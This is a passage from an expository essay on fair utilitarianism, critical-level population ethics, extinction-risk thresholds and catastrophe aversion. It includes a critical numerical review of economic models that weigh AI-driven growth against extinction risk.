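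The gap is large enough to affect policy. A bolder person needs consumption of only 1.65 to reach a utility of 0.5. If a drug turned cautious people into bolder ones but reduced each person's sure consumption from 2 to 1.7, fair utilitarianism would approve of giving it to all thirteen. They would end up poorer, and they would face no risk with or without the drug.

The lower certainty equivalent can't justify this verdict, since the certainty equivalent of a sure 2 is 2 for everyone. Applying the principle only when there is real risk doesn't avoid the verdict, because the proof works just as well with a tiny risk in place of each sure amount, and the resulting formula still applies to certain outcomes.

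In their defence, Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that the natural alternative, neutrality between attitudes to risk, is impossible for an evaluator who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions. Neutrality would mean that people who face the same common risk always have the same expected utility. Applied to sure amounts, this would require the cautious person's scaled utility function to equal the bolder person's at every level of consumption. But scaling can only stretch a curve and move it up or down, which cannot turn 1 − 1/c into ln c.

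The opposite principle, that replacing someone with a more cautious person never makes things worse, is also impossible to satisfy. If two curves meet at the critical level, the more curved one must fall below the other somewhere. Worst-to-best scaling is not a counterexample, because it places the cautious person higher only between 0.25 and 8. At 16, the bolder person has 1.2 and the cautious person 1.02.

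This is a good argument for social aversion to risk aversion over any rival principle of the same form, but it doesn't show that caution makes a life go worse. An evaluator could take it as a reason to reject Harsanyi's framework, for example by giving up ex ante Pareto and valuing consumption the same way for everyone.

Priority above the line is a separate difficulty. A cautious person with 2 has a slope of 0.25, and a bolder person with 3 has a slope of 0.33. The evaluator should therefore take from the cautious person, who has less and whom she already counts as worse off, and give to the bolder one. The division of Advance's good state also favours the bolder people, who get 15.5 each, while the cautious get 3.94 each. Fleurbaey and Zuber accept that utilitarianism can have disturbing consequences of this sort when people's preferences differ.

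One prioritarian remedy is to apply the same concave function to everyone's scaled utility before adding. With the function −e^(−v), the slopes become 0.15 for the cautious person, who has 2, and 0.11 for the bolder person, who has 3, so the transfer now goes from the richer person to the poorer one.

This approach violates ex ante Pareto. Applying −e^(−v) to ln c gives −1/c, so the evaluator would treat bolder people as though they were cautious and overrule them even when they all wanted Advance.

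### Whether VNM utility measures well-being

A utilitarian could defend taking from the cautious person by saying that extra consumption does her less good. That is true if her VNM utility measures how well her life goes. Sen argued that Harsanyi had given no reason to think it does, and John Weymark developed the criticism in a 1991 survey. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) separate two objections that readers often treat as one.

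Sen's main point is that VNM utility and well-being may rank riskless outcomes in the same order and still have curves of different shapes. Suppose ln c measures the well-being that both a cautious person and a bolder one get from consumption, and the cautious person is only warier of gambles. Then adding the bolder person's ln c to the cautious person's 1 − 1/c doesn't add up their well-being. On these assumptions, the cautious person with a sure consumption of 2 is as well off as anyone else with 2, and would benefit as much from a little more.

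Weymark argues that VNM theory starts only from a ranking of gambles. Expected utility is a convenient way to represent that ranking, but any increasing function of it works equally well. For instance, a bolder person's certainty equivalent is e raised to the power of her expected utility, and it ranks every gamble in the same order. Harsanyi's sum becomes a sum of logarithms for the bolder group when it is written in terms of certainty equivalents. The social ranking stays the same, but its formula is no longer a plain sum of people's utilities, so the addition in Harsanyi's theorem may only reflect the choice of notation.

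Harsanyi thought Sen was arguing over vocabulary. He replied that someone who always picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of VNM utilities is acting as a utilitarian and gains nothing by refusing to call those utilities welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin give a more formal answer. They begin with a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's well-being, wᵢ, and ranks certain outcomes by the sum of these measures. They assume that this person can extend her ranking to gambles while maximising expected utility and respecting ex ante Pareto. Her own VNM function must then be some increasing function F of total well-being. By Harsanyi's theorem it is also a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities, each of which is an increasing function of that person's well-being. So

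F(w₁ + … + wₙ) = F₁(w₁) + … + Fₙ(wₙ).

If well-being varies continuously and people's levels can vary independently enough, the only solutions are straight lines with a common slope. Each person's well-being therefore equals her VNM utility, up to a choice of unit and zero.

Measuring everyone's well-being by the same function can conflict with Harsanyi's approach when people differ in risk aversion. Suppose a utilitarian measures well-being by ln c, where c is consumption. She thinks it equally good to give a bolder and a cautious person 1 and 4, 2 and 2, or 4 and 1 respectively, because the logarithms add up to ln 4 each time. If she also follows Harsanyi, some weighted sum of the bolder person's utility, ln c, and the cautious person's, −1/c, must be the same in all three cases. Weights of 0.54 and 1 give about −0.25 for both unequal divisions but −0.125 for the equal one, and no other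 positive weights make all three sums equal.

This answers Sen only for utilitarians who accept ex ante Pareto. Anyone who believes that ln c measures the cautious person's well-being can coherently reply that the evaluator should promote well-being and override cautious people's choices between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only that Harsanyi's argument was incomplete, not mistaken. For other evaluators who accept Harsanyi's conditions, they derive only a weighted sum, so their result doesn't single out the weights of fair utilitarianism.

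Greaves defends Harsanyi on philosophical grounds in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Greaves doubts that Sen's question had an answer before decision theory. Suppose somebody unloading cubic boxes asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. People agree about which boxes are bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "twice as big" refers to length, area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similar. Earlier utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for a person, but they had not settled how to compare the sizes of the differences. If so, Harsanyi could make the word more precise by tying it to VNM utility without changing the subject.

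In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark partly revises his earlier view. He grants that a proposal by Broome and Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

The main limit of Greaves's defence for comparing populations is that it concerns the shape of a single person's well-being scale and deliberately sets aside comparisons between people. It could show that 1 − 1/c has the right shape for a cautious person, but not that her 0.5 and a bolder person's 0.69 are amounts of the same thing. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) instead assume a single ranking that covers comparisons both within and between lives, and prove that it determines the social ranking uniquely. The evaluator then has no weights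 to choose, but she must already have decided how a cautious person's life with a sure 2 compares with a bolder person's.

Fleurbaey and Zuber openly make a value judgement here. They present social aversion to risk aversion as a principle of fairness, not as a finding about how cautious people feel. An evaluator can agree with Greaves about the meaning of "well-being" and still think that two people who each have a sure 2 are equally well off, whatever their attitudes to risk.

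## Choosing the critical level and valuing extinction

An evaluator who uses fair utilitarianism must pick a critical level before she can rank policies that change who exists. She can't avoid this choice by extending the Pareto principle to people who exist under only one policy. Under the extended principle, an outcome would be better if somebody prefers it and nobody is in a position to prefer the alternative. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) uses an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin to explain why this extension fails.

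| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 2 | 1 | Ω |
| Second outcome | 1 | Ω | 2 |
| Third outcome | Ω | 2 | 1 |

Only person 1 exists in both the first and second outcomes, and she prefers the first. Only person 3 exists in both the second and third, and prefers the second. Only person 2 exists in both the third and first, and prefers the third. The extended principle therefore ranks the outcomes in a cycle.

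Sakamoto proves that a far weaker principle leads to the same circle. This principle applies only when all but one of the possible people strictly prefer one outcome to another and the remaining person has no basis for comparing them. To avoid the circle, an evaluator must either compare only populations of the same size or make an assumption about how good it is to exist, such as a critical level. An evaluator who adds up well-being above a critical level finds Temkin's three outcomes equally good, because each contains two people with a total well-being of 3.

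### A rule for risk and changing populations

Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, derived a family of rules with this feature for outcomes without risk. They called it critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, extended it to risky prospects. The extended rule ranks prospects by

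W(f) = Σₛ p(s) × Σᵢ [φ(fᵢ(s)) − φ(c)],

where p(s) is the probability of state s and c is the critical level. This is the formula from Gustafsson and colleagues' variable-population theorem, except that the states need not be equally probable.

In a state with nobody in it, the inner sum has no terms, so its value is zero. Extinction is still a loss if the alternative is a state in which many people live well above c, and the loss is that state's whole value.

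*Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* (Spears and Zuber, 2021) gives three sets of axioms that each lead to exactly this rule. All three sets include anonymity, continuity and the existence of a critical level in at least one case, much as in Gustafsson and colleagues' theorem. They also require the evaluator to maximise the expected value of some social objective and, when there is no risk and the same people exist in both outcomes, to count one outcome as better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

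These assumptions allow many rules, including averaging. Spears and Zuber's main new axiom, "no leveling down for probabilistic lives", rules out some of them by linking well-being to the chance of existing. If one possible person would have a higher level of well-being than another, and the evaluator can give either of them the better chance of being born, the axiom requires her to give it to the one who would live better. Spears and Zuber illustrate this with four equally probable states.

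| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A: Ann | 2 | 2 | Ω | Ω |
| Prospect A: Bob | Ω | Ω | Ω | 1 |
| Prospect A: Cara | Ω | 1 | Ω | Ω |
| Prospect B: Ann | 2 | Ω | Ω | Ω |
| Prospect B: Bob | Ω | Ω | 1 | 1 |
| Prospect B: Cara | Ω | 1 | Ω | Ω |

Ann would live at 2 and Bob at 1. Ann is more likely to exist under A and Bob under B, while nothing changes for Cara. The axiom therefore selects A. Rules that take the equally distributed equivalent in each state can select B, which Spears and Zuber attribute to the inequality between Ann and Cara in state 2 of prospect A.

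Expected average well-being, which has no aversion to inequality, also ranks B higher if the empty state counts as zero, by 1.25 to 1.125, so inequality isn't the whole explanation. Under B somebody is alive in every state, whereas A has a one in four chance of an empty world. An evaluator who thinks extinction is bad over and above the loss of the individual lives could reasonably choose B. The axiom rules out her view from the start, so she shouldn't treat the theorem as an argument against it.

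Spears and Zuber's second set of axioms replaces this axiom with two others. Under the first, adding a group of people whose levels of well-being don't depend on what happens to two prospects can't change how the prospects are ranked. Under the second, the evaluator is neutral about risks to the number of people if everyone alive would have the same level of well-being. A sure population of 10 billion is then exactly as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion. Spears and Zuber concede that some readers will see this neutrality as a drawback of the rule. Under the third set, society prefers one prospect to another if it gives every person a better gamble, judging each gamble as if that person were the only one in the world. The third set also requires the critical level to be the same however many others exist and however well off they are.

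Spears and Zuber count everyone who has ever lived, so in practice extinction never leaves a population of zero. The past is the same in every state, so it does not affect the comparison under an additive rule. The published version, *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022), leaves out empty populations for simplicity and notes that an evaluator could include them by setting their value to zero.

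### Well-being or consumption

Bossert and colleagues define the critical level as a level of lifetime well-being, but fair utilitarianism defines it as a level of consumption. The two match only if everybody has the same well-being at that level of consumption.

Suppose the evaluator measures well-being by the scaled utilities from the running example, ln c for the bolder group and 1 − 1/c for the cautious group. If she sets the critical level at a well-being of 0, both groups reach it at a consumption of 1. If she raises it to 0.5, a bolder newcomer needs a consumption of 1.65 to reach it and a cautious newcomer needs 2. If she raises it to 1, the bolder newcomer needs 2.72, but no amount of consumption is enough for the cautious newcomer, whose utility never reaches 1. The evaluator would then have to count the birth of any cautious person, however rich, as a loss.

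A critical level in consumption avoids this result, and the evaluator can state it without deciding how to compare the well-being of different people. But consumption leaves out much of what makes a life go well. Suppose two people each consume 1 a year, but one lives for eighty years and the other dies at five. Few would say that adding one to the world is as good as adding the other. An evaluator who uses a critical level in consumption therefore has to assume that the people she compares are equal in health, length of life and everything else that matters.

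### The cost of a low level and of a high one

The evaluator also has to decide where to put the critical level. Suppose that, for the people in the example, life becomes worth living at a consumption of 0.5. If the evaluator puts the critical level there too, on the view that any life worth living makes the world better, then 2,801 bolder people living at 0.51 count as better than twenty living at 8. Each of the 2,801 adds only 0.02, but together they outweigh the twenty. This is an instance of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very well-off people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better.

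She can avoid this by setting the critical level at 1, but then people between 0.5 and 1 count as losses even though their lives are worth living. A bolder person at 0.8 contributes −0.22, so 125 such people count as worse than twenty people at 0.25, whose lives are not worth living. The higher the critical level, the more good lives count as losses. If it were above 2, every life under Hold would count as a loss, and certain extinction would be better than Hold.

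Economists disagree about which drawback to accept. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson argued in 2005 for a positive critical level, above the point where life becomes worth living. Spears, commenting on elliottthornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), urged philosophers to stop assuming that a satisfactory theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. *The axiomatic approach to population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2003) describes families of rules that avoid both problems, escaping the repugnant conclusion while still giving priority to lives worth living. But these rules violate an important independence condition, so an evaluator who derived critical levels from separability can't use them.

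*Population ethics under risk* (Arrhenius and Stefánsson, 2025) shows that a high critical level gives less protection than it seems to once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the critical level is 1 and an evaluator must choose between twenty people at 8 for sure, with a total value of 41.6, and a gamble with a 99% chance of 1,000 people at 1.01 and a 1% chance of 1,527 people at 8. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, so she must take it, and she will almost certainly end up with a large population just above the critical level.

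She could make the likely outcome much worse and the gamble would still be ranked higher, as long as she also improved the unlikely one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that this holds for any rule that maximises an expected value with no upper limit. Total, average and critical-level utilitarianism are rules of this kind unless there is a limit on how much value a population can have. For critical-level utilitarianism, capping individual well-being doesn't set such a limit, because the number of people could still grow indefinitely. The cautious group's utility, for example, is capped at 1 per person, but a planner can always add more people to the prize.

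They also show that the paradoxes of population ethics do not matter less when every choice is a gamble. If no ranking of riskless outcomes can satisfy a set of conditions, no ranking of gambles can satisfy those conditions together with statewise dominance. This is because we can construct gambles that differ only in one state, where each gamble yields one of the outcomes that cause the conflict. Statewise dominance then reproduces the original conflict among the gambles.

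### How much extinction risk to accept

Now suppose that the bad state of Advance is extinction rather than collapse, and that the twenty people have not been born yet. Under Hold, all of them will be born and consume 2. Under Advance, they will all be born and consume 8 unless humanity dies out first, in which case none of them will exist.

If everybody has the utility function u and the critical level is a consumption of z, Hold is worth u(2) − u(z) per person. Advance is worth (1 − p) × [u(8) − u(z)], where p is the probability of extinction. The two are equal when

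p = [u(8) − u(2)] / [u(8) − u(z)].

Advance is better at any risk below this threshold. The next table gives the threshold for a population of bolder people, a population of cautious people, and the original mixture of seven and thirteen under fair utilitarianism.

| Critical level | Bolder | Cautious | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 4% | 23% |

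The numerator is each person's gain if Advance succeeds. The denominator is the loss if a person who would have had 8 never exists. Lowering the critical level leaves the gain unchanged but increases the loss, so the evaluator accepts less risk. As z falls from 1 to 0.1, the loss for the bolder group increases only from 2.1 to 4.4, because logarithms change slowly. For the cautious group, it increases from 0.9 to 9.9, because most of the value of a cautious person's consumption comes from the first small amounts, and the loss from extinction includes those amounts when the critical level is low.

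Relative risk aversion matters about as much. At a critical level of 1, the threshold is 24% if relative risk aversion is 3 and about 1.6% if it is 7, the top of the range that the evidence on household consumption supports.

For the bolder group, a large enough prize can always justify the risk of extinction. At a critical level of 1, for example, the evaluator should accept a 90% risk if success meant a consumption of 1,024. For the cautious group, the highest acceptable risk can never exceed half the critical level, however rich the survivors become, so at a critical level of 0.1 the limit is 5%.

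In the threshold formula, extinction counts exactly as if everyone who is missing were alive at the critical level. With z at 0.25, the thresholds are 40% and 9.7%, the same as for the original Advance, in which everyone survives at 0.25. So for people not yet born, collapse is worse than extinction if it leaves them below the critical level and better if it leaves them above it.

At a critical level of 1, this changes the choice for the cautious population. If the 20% risk is of collapse, Hold is better, at 0.5 per person compared with 0.1 for Advance. If the risk is of extinction, Advance is better, at 0.7. An evaluator who finds this unacceptable has a reason to choose a critical level below 0.25, or to doubt that the value of extinction is only the sum of the values of the missing lives.

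### People already alive

These thresholds do not apply to people who are alive when extinction happens. Because they have existed, their entry should be the lifetime well-being of someone who dies early, not Ω. They exist in every state, so the critical level cancels out when the evaluator compares Hold and Advance. Their part of the comparison then depends on how bad they themselves consider an early death, which the evaluator has to learn from their choices about risks to their lives.

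Suppose a living cautious person thinks dying early is as bad as spending a whole life at 0.25. She will accept Advance only if the risk is below 9.7%, whatever the critical level is. Now suppose twenty such people are alive and another twenty cautious people may be born later. The evaluator adds up both groups' utilities, and at a critical level of 1 the threshold rises to 16%. If 180 people may be born later instead of twenty, it is 32%.

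So including more future people makes the evaluator more willing to risk extinction in this example, even though concern for future people usually counts in favour of preventing it. This happens because future people also share in the riches if Advance succeeds, and at this critical level they lose less by never existing than the living lose by dying. With the critical level at 0.1, adding future people lowers the threshold instead, because the threshold for the unborn is only 4%.

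### Collapse compared with extinction

Under fair utilitarianism, greater risk aversion can lower the value of preventing extinction relative to preventing collapse. Suppose the critical level is 1 and people would have had 8 without a catastrophe. For the bolder group, the loss per person is ln 8 − ln 0.25 = 3.47 if collapse reduces them to 0.25, and ln 8 = 2.08 if extinction means they never exist. For the cautious group, the losses are 3.875 and 0.875. Collapse is therefore 1.7 times as bad as extinction for the bolder group and 4.4 times as bad for the cautious one.

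This is a calculation from the running example, not a result of Fleurbaey and Zuber's. It doesn't depend on how they scale utility, because changing a group's scale multiplies both of its losses by the same number. It does depend on the critical level. For more risk-averse people, a greater share of the loss comes at low levels of consumption. This makes collapse worse relative to extinction if it takes them below the critical level, and less bad if it leaves them above it. At a critical level of 0.1, extinction is 1.3 times as bad as collapse for the bolder population and 2.5 times as bad for the cautious one.

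The comparison also covers only one generation. If the survivors' descendants recover and consume 8, extinction also prevents those later lives, while collapse does not. At a critical level of 1 and with generations of equal size, extinction becomes worse than collapse for the bolder population once one later generation recovers, and for the cautious population once four do. An evaluator who expects a collapse to end within a few generations should therefore still prioritize preventing extinction for either population.

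Awkwardly, if she could save only one of two populations from extinction, each with twenty future people at 8, she would also favor the bolder one. Its extinction would be a loss of 41.6 and the cautious one's a loss of 17.5, even though the people in both would be equally rich and face no further risk. Anyone who doubted that a cautious person with a sure 2 is worse off than a bolder person with the same amount will also doubt that she should favor the bolder population.

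### Models that weigh growth against extinction

Some economists have applied the same kind of calculation to artificial intelligence, which could speed up growth but might also cause extinction. Charles Jones described this trade-off in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) and examined spending to reduce the risk in a 2025 paper. He assumes constant relative risk aversion, as do Growiec and Prettner in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They credit him with observing that the tolerable risk depends mainly on whether utility has an upper limit.

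Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, consumption might grow by 20% or 30% a year, but the AI may take over and cause human extinction. The planner's utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence and θ is relative risk aversion. When θ is 1, this becomes ln C, and when it is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C. These are the scaled utilities of the bolder and cautious groups with the critical level at subsistence. Utility also falls to zero at death, so the model treats the years a living person loses like the years of people who are never born.

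The planner also discounts future utility. The next table uses a discount rate of 3% a year and AI-driven growth of 30%. The middle column shows the highest chance of immediate extinction the planner would accept. The last column shows the earliest date of certain extinction the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth until then.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest chance of immediate extinction | Earliest date of certain extinction |
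|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any chance below 100% | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 379 years |

(The discussion in the paper puts the figure for 1.5 at 0.0028%, but this is a slip, since the paper's own table gives 0.0028 as a proportion.)

With a risk aversion coefficient of 0.7, the growing future has infinite value, so the planner accepts any gamble that leaves some chance of reaching it. This is an extreme case of the problem Arrhenius and Stefánsson describe. Above 1, utility has a ceiling and people today are already close to it, so even enormous wealth would add almost no utility. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour fall there. But they warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may make the decision, and may be much less risk-averse than everyone else.

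The tiny figures for 1.5 and 2 depend heavily on the critical level, the consumption level at which utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner start every simulation from today's consumption, and their results imply that this is about 47,000 times the critical level. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, the critical level would be $1 a year. The next table applies their formula to lower multiples and leaves everything else unchanged.

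| Relative risk aversion | Today's consumption is 47,000 times the critical level | 20 times | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 72% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.00115% | 2.7% | 28% |

At a relative risk aversion of 2, changing the multiple from 47,000 to 20 makes the tolerable risk more than two thousand times as large. Growiec and Prettner call their conclusions robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but the claim that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no extinction risk is not robust to the choice of multiple. At a multiple of 20, the planner would still be far more cautious than with logarithmic utility, and with a relative risk aversion of 3 would tolerate a risk of about 0.1%.

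The dates in the earlier table come mostly from discounting. When relative risk aversion is 1.5, faster growth raises the total value of the future by only about 0.28%. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after 196 years makes up about the same share of the total, so the planner would accept extinction at that date in exchange for faster growth. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived critical-level rules from the principle that the ranking shouldn't depend on how well off the dead were, and found that these rules exclude social discounting. Without discounting, Growiec and Prettner's planner would never accept certain extinction at any date, because that would mean exchanging a future of infinite value for one of finite value.

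Discounting has the opposite effect on the acceptable risk of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility and 30% growth, a planner who discounts at 5% a year accepts a 34% chance of extinction, while one who discounts at 0.2% accepts 88%. The gamble resolves at once, so a more patient planner gives more weight to the centuries of wealth that follow if it succeeds.

Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that works well at first and fails later. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and a negligible chance of immediate extinction, the planner accepts about a 1.2% chance of extinction after fifty years. That is more than four times the 0.28% chance it accepts when extinction would be immediate, because discounting reduces the loss and people enjoy fifty years of growth first. If the danger instead rises as the economy grows, a planner with a relative risk aversion of 1.5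 or 2 rejects the technology unless the link between growth and danger is extremely weak.

An evaluator may accept a risk when the only alternative is to give up the technology, yet still be willing to give up consumption to reduce that risk. In the running example, with the critical level at 1, both uniform populations should accept Advance with a 20% risk of extinction. But if the evaluator could remove that risk by reducing consumption after success, she should be willing to cut it from 8 to as low as 5.3 for the bolder population and 3.3 for the cautious one. The acceptable cut is larger for the cautious population, even though its extinction is a smaller loss on the fair utilitarian scale, because it also gains less from consumption above 3.3.

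Growiec and Prettner likewise find that a planner with logarithmic utility would pay a great deal to reduce extinction risk but would accept a large risk that couldn't be avoided. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. This conclusion depends less on the critical level than their thresholds for giving up the technology do, because even an evaluator who accepts a large gamble has good reason to pay to reduce the risk.

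## Deciding whether society should be more cautious than its members

The thresholds for extinction risk came from adding up people's utilities, so any caution in them came from the people concerned. Some evaluators think society should be more cautious than that and avoid a common disaster even when every member would take the risk. But adding up utilities already changes a group's caution in odd ways, even before evaluators deliberately add more.

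### How cautious a group is

A more cautious member does not necessarily make a group more cautious, partly because of how members share risk. *Saving, Risk Sharing, and Preferences for Risk* (Mazzocco 2004) models a household as a group whose members share risk efficiently. *Collective risk aversion* (Jouini, Napp and Nocetti 2013) shows that when two people share risk efficiently, making one or both of them more tolerant of risk makes the pair more tolerant at some levels of total wealth and less tolerant at others.

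The utility functions in the running example are enough to produce this. Suppose a bolder person and a partner divide their total consumption so as to maximise the sum of their utilities, scaled to have the same slope at 1. The pair's relative risk aversion is then

R = C / (c₁/R₁ + c₂/R₂),

where C is their total consumption, c₁ and c₂ are their shares, and R₁ and R₂ are their own levels of relative risk aversion. The bolder person's R is 1. The table compares a partner whose R is 2 with one whose R is 3.

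| Total consumption | Pair's R if the partner's is 2 | Pair's R if the partner's is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

When the pair has more than about 9 to share, replacing a partner whose R is 2 with one whose R is 3 makes the pair less cautious. With 30 to share, the first partner gets 5 and the bolder person gets 25, while the second partner gets 3 and the bolder person gets 27. The bolder person then absorbs 96% of any small gain or loss instead of 91%, so the pair behaves more like the bolder person. When the pair is poor, the cautious partner has the larger share and the effect reverses.

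*Intra household Risk Sharing* (2026), which extends Mazzocco's model, describes the arrangement as the bolder partner partially insuring the more cautious one. In a calibrated model of two-earner couples, *Intra-Household Risk Sharing in Collective Portfolio Choice Models* finds that widening the gap between the partners' risk aversion, without changing the average, makes a couple take substantially more financial risk. Chambers and Echenique (2012), in *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, identify a family of rules, including adding up certainty equivalents, under which a household is less risk averse than any of its members.

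A group's attitude to inequality can also lead it to take a gamble because its members have become more risk averse. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi, 2020) compares a risk-neutral pair with the same pair after both become risk averse, with a utility function such as √c. Suppose they choose between a sure outcome, in which one person has 16 and the other nothing, and a gamble that gives both of them either 5 or 6. If utilities are added up, the risk-neutral pair takes the sure outcome, because its total of 16 exceeds the gamble's 10 or 12. The risk-averse pair takes the gamble, because √16 + √0 is 4, while even the worse result of the gamble gives 2 × √5, or about 4.5. Greater risk aversion gives equality more weight in the total, and here the gamble is the more equal choice.

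Keeping everyone equal within each state removes both complications. For such prospects, Fleurbaey and Zuber obtain a weighted sum of the members' VNM functions, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Society's relative risk aversion is then an average of its members' levels, weighted by the slope of each person's scaled utility function. With the fair utilitarian scale, the mixed twenty have an R of 1.88 at a quarter of subsistence, 1.48 at 2 and 1.19 at 8, so the group's relative risk aversion falls as it gets richer even though no member's does.

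Given this average, replacing a member makes the group more cautious if the person leaving is no more cautious than the rest of the group on average, and the newcomer is at least as cautious as that average and more cautious than the person leaving. Replacing one of the seven with a cautious person therefore always makes the group more cautious. Replacing a cautious person with someone whose R is 3 can make it less cautious, as in a pair where each person has 8 and the other member is bolder. There the pair's R falls from 1.11 to 1.03, because the newcomer's utility function is so flat at 8 that it hardly affects the average.

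### One large disaster or many small ones

Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another is certain to kill ten. Both kill ten people on average, but someone who is averse to catastrophes prefers the ten certain deaths.

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, give a general definition under which one risk is more catastrophic than another if the expected number of deaths is the same but the possible numbers are more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic risk, catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference. If an evaluator measures the badness of d deaths by d^γ, she is catastrophe averse when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, a 1% risk of 1,000 deaths has an expected badness of 10,000, while ten certain deaths have a badness of 100.

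Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is neutral toward catastrophes because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life. At $8 million, the figure Rheinberger and Treich give for the US Environmental Protection Agency, removing any hazard with 10 expected deaths is worth $80 million. Some European regulators build in aversion to catastrophes by limiting how often accidents of each size may happen, and the limit can fall faster than the number of deaths rises. Under one common form of the rule, a slope of 2 means that accidents killing at least 1,000 people must be a hundred times rarer than those killing at least 100. Rheinberger and Treich object that these standards have little theoretical foundation.

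Some examples favor splitting a group up to avoid losing everyone at once, and others favor keeping it together. The US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each flight has a 1% chance of crashing, flying together gives a 1% chance that both die, and flying separately cuts this to 0.01%. But flying separately also raises the chance that at least one of them dies from 1% to 1.99%. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each has a one in four chance of dying however they split up. Schelling thought that they should fly together, because then nobody is likely to be left grieving.

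The President's case depends on what happens to other people afterwards. Fleurbaey thinks catastrophe aversion in general does too, and that it appeals to us because a disaster in one generation might endanger the next. If the evaluator's table already includes the later generations' losses, she counts the same harm twice by adding a penalty for catastrophe, unless she has some further reason for it.

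### Keeney's result

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that when people's risks are independent, a preference for spreading risk fairly conflicts with catastrophe aversion. If two people's chances of dying are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both die is p₁p₂. When the sum of the two risks is fixed, this product is largest if the risks are equal. For example, if the risks are 10% and 0%, at most one person can die. If they are 5% each, the chance of two deaths rises to 0.25%, and the chance of no deaths rises from 90% to 90.25%.

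Let v(0), v(1) and v(2) be the value the evaluator gives to no deaths, one and two. Her expected value is a constant plus

p₁p₂ × [v(0) − 2v(1) + v(2)].

She prefers equal risks only if the bracket is positive. A positive bracket implies catastrophe acceptance, meaning that an even chance of two deaths or none is better than one certain death.

The theorem does not determine which preference to give up. Fleurbaey cites Keeney in support of spreading risk, while Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, cite him as an advocate of avoiding catastrophes.

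The theorem also depends on people's risks being independent, but an evaluator can sometimes choose how those risks are related. Gajdos and colleagues describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper could hold a fair lottery for the two places, or let everyone board and accept an even chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each passenger has an even chance of dying either way. The lottery makes the risks equal and rules out four deaths, so it satisfies both a concern for equal risk and an aversion to catastrophe. However, the passengers can't all share the same fate under the lottery, because exactly two of them will die.

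### What people say they prefer

If most people were averse to catastrophes, an evaluator might adopt that attitude on their behalf, but Rheinberger and Treich's review suggests that most are not. Of the nineteen results in their table of studies on life-and-death choices, thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

In one of these studies, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought so, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. In a Swedish survey on traffic safety, members of the public also preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while public administrators were evenly divided. The clearest sign of aversion among officials comes from 22 senior French administrators, but they were responsible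 for local safety and may have been thinking of their jobs.

Wording strongly affects how cautious people's choices are. In the best-known experiment, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving no one. When the question described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme. When it described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both lives and deaths, 43% chose the certain programme.

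Some of the apparent acceptance probably reflects a concern for fairness, as Keeney's result would predict. In a study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give the northerners a 5% risk and the southerners 15%. All but one chose equal risks, although this makes the number of deaths slightly more variable. When the same people said which option was fairer, their answers almost perfectly matched their choices. This doesn't mean they liked the small extra chance of a very large death toll.

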